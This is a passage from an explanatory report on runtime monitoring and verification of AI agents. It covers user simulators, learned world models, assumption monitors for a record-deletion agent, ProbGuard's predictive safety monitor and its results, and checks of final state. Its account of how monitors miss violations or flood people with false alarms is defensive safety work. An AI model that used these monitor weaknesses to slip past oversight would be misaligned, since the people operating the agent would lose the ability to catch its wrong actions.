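Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tests whether a simulator reproduces the successes and failures of recorded human conversations before anyone relies on it at scale. For the deletion company, simulated approvers could help find software faults cheaply, but they can't be used to estimate *p*, because there is no evidence that a model told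 to play a tired approver misses the same records as a tired person.

### Learned models of the world

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent learn to predict its environment while building a simpler model of it that a model checker can search. The agent would keep measuring how far the model differs from what it observes, and rely on the analysis only where the difference is small enough.

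In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is a research agenda, not a working system, but the principle is useful now. A model should come with a record of where its evidence comes from, and nobody should rely on a proof about places the model has no evidence for.

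Validating such a model is hard because there is no correct model of the real world to compare it with. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with nine simple games for which the researchers had written reference models. Five language models produced 135 models of these games from descriptions. Of these, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The other 106 were not necessarily wrong, since one model may split a situation into two states where another uses one. For open-ended situations, the researchers propose that people mark which features a model must, may and must not include, but they had not yet tried this.

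The deletion company can test its model against its own logs. If the logs show a sequence of events that the model rules out, such as the deletion of a record with a "keep" mark, the model is wrong. Even if they don't, the model may still be wrong about events that have not happened yet, such as a product recall. The company can also write down predictions and then check them. For example, the loss estimate implies that approvers let through between eight and nine wrong deletions a month, and checking a sample of deleted records would show whether that is roughly right.

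### A monitor for one assumption

Most monitors for agents check what the agent does, but an agent can behave as specified even when an assumption fails. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier work in which engineers write each assumption about the environment once, in a formal notation, and use it both in model checking and as a monitor during operation.

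The second half of E1 suits this approach. It requires any need that arises before a deletion to be in the database before the deletion. Let *c* be the time when a customer contacts the company, *e* the time when a clerk enters the request and *d* the time when the agent deletes the record. The assumption has failed if

c < d < e

Take the warranty claim made by telephone: the customer calls at ten, the agent deletes the record at half past eleven and the clerk enters the claim at two. The code that enforces S found no claim and acted correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists five things to specify for each monitored condition, which here would be:

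| Item | For this monitor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Needs that arise before a deletion are in the database before it |
| Signal and how often to check it | Times from the telephone system and the database, compared whenever a clerk enters a request |
| Threshold | One case of c < d < e |
| Response and deadline | The code stops deleting within a minute, and the backup team restores the record within two days |
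| Authority | The manager of the customer database decides when deletions resume |

This monitor reports the failure at two o'clock, after the deletion but well within the 30-day recovery period. The delay between *c* and *e* gives an earlier warning. If clerks usually enter requests within an hour and the delay grows to four hours, a wrong deletion has become more likely.

The monitor needs a third result besides "holds" and "violated". If the telephone system stops sending its log, the monitor has no evidence either way and should report "unknown". The code should then wait, because a short delay does little harm. The company also has to check the restorations before the backup program discards a last copy, so a monthly check could come too late.

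Some assumptions weaken gradually, and a single threshold handles them badly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes earlier research that updates probabilities in a safety argument with counts gathered in operation. In a simple version, a company that starts with 9 successes in 10 restorations and then sees 16 in 20 would lower its estimated success rate from 90 to 83 percent. After replacing the backup system, it should discard the old counts, since they describe equipment it no longer uses.

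### Predicting a violation

ProbGuard, the monitor that learns from an agent's past runs, is meant to warn before anything unsafe happens. The example in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

To use ProbGuard, engineers choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and on 31 of those times (16.85 percent) it turned the stove on next. A model checker then calculates the probability that a run in its current state will remain safe. If this probability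 falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

| Household tests | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent. The 80.4 percent completion rate quoted for ProbGuard is relative to the agent without a monitor. With warnings, the agent completed fewer than half of all tasks.

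In the driving tests, earlier warnings came with more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in safe runs and warned of violations an average of 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75 percent. At 0.7, the average warning came 38.66 seconds ahead in one scenario, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run.

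Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each household task, but by their analysis a formal guarantee requires at least 530. ProbGuard also does not update its learned probabilities during use, so they could be wrong for a new version of the agent. A company using ProbGuard should therefore add these probabilities to its register as another assumption. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during operation the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

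### Checking the result

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a correct tool call does not show that the system reached the desired state. They recommend comparing the observed state with the objective rather than relying on the model's own account of whether it succeeded. Such checks may be uncommon in practice. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents on this question, only 16 percent reported cross-checking that actions had their intended results.

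For the deletion agent, a nightly program could check that every customer with an unpaid invoice in the accounts system still has a record in the customer database. This would reveal a wrong deletion whatever caused it, including another program that bypassed the agent's checks. A second query could look for records that the company should already have erased, which a count of blocked actions would miss. Sah and colleagues similarly found that the agents they tested could have most of their violations blocked and still complete almost nothing safely.

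A check of the final state needs a good definition of success. In a study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. They also judged 33 percent of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. One problem is that the check accepts only one expected database, although there may be several good ways to solve a customer's problem. Stating what must be true at the end, as τ²-bench does, is safer than prescribing the whole result. Action checks are still necessary, because the final database can be correct even if the agent showed somebody private data along the way.

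### When to check again

An entry in the register is valid only for the system and people its evidence came from. The company generally needs a new proof when the code, S, R or the wording of an assumption changes, and a new measurement when something changes how often an assumption holds.

| Change | Renewed proof or model checking | Renewed measurement |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Not for S, since its proof allows any proposal | Wrong deletions among its proposals, and any monitor learned from old runs |
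| New tool for the agent | Yes, to show that it cannot bypass the code enforcing S | Faults in the tool and its connections |
| New version of the enforcing code | Yes | The connections around it |
| New rule for setting flags | Yes, for the combined model | A new sample for E1 |
| Fewer approvers or legal staff | Only if roles or permissions change | E3, E4a, E4b and E4d |
| People adapting to the agent | Only if an assumption has to change | E3 and the delay in E1, on fixed dates |

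People adapt without announcing it, so no event can prompt a new measurement. Approvers may grow complacent, and clerks may enter claims later once they believe the agent rarely deletes anything important. If a new measurement shows that an assumption no longer holds, the company has to weaken that assumption and derive R again.

Changes also affect work in progress. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) argues that a new model or policy must preserve the meaning of pending actions and earlier commitments. Suppose the managers shorten the retention period from seven years to five while an approved plan is waiting to run. The approver agreed to a list drawn up under the old rule, so the code should either carry out exactly that list or request approval again. Gopinath adds that recording a change does not prove that the new version still meets its obligations.

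### Costs and false alarms

Much of the cost is staff time. If checking a flagged record takes two minutes, checking 3,000 takes 100 hours. Simulated conversations are far cheaper. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, one of the more faithful simulators cost about 1.75 cents per conversation, not counting the agent being tested. The company can't measure everything equally well. In the earlier loss estimate, wrong flags and failed restorations changed the result far more than a few percentage points in *p* did, so E1 and E4c deserve the largest samples.

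False alarms add a continuing burden. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of wrong deletions and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct ones. If about nine of every 1,000 deletions are wrong, it raises about eight true alarms and 50 false ones per 1,000. Whoever handles the alarms finds a mistake in only about one in seven and may begin to dismiss them without looking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists this kind of overload among the ways a monitor can fail, along with out-of-date information and wrong thresholds.

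It helps to match the response to the certainty of the alarm, for example by postponing one deletion until the next day when an alarm is uncertain and stopping all deletions when a violation is confirmed. Raising a threshold also reduces alarms, but it changes what the company notices, as it did at Bhopal. The register should therefore record who raised the threshold, why, and which failures the monitor will now miss.
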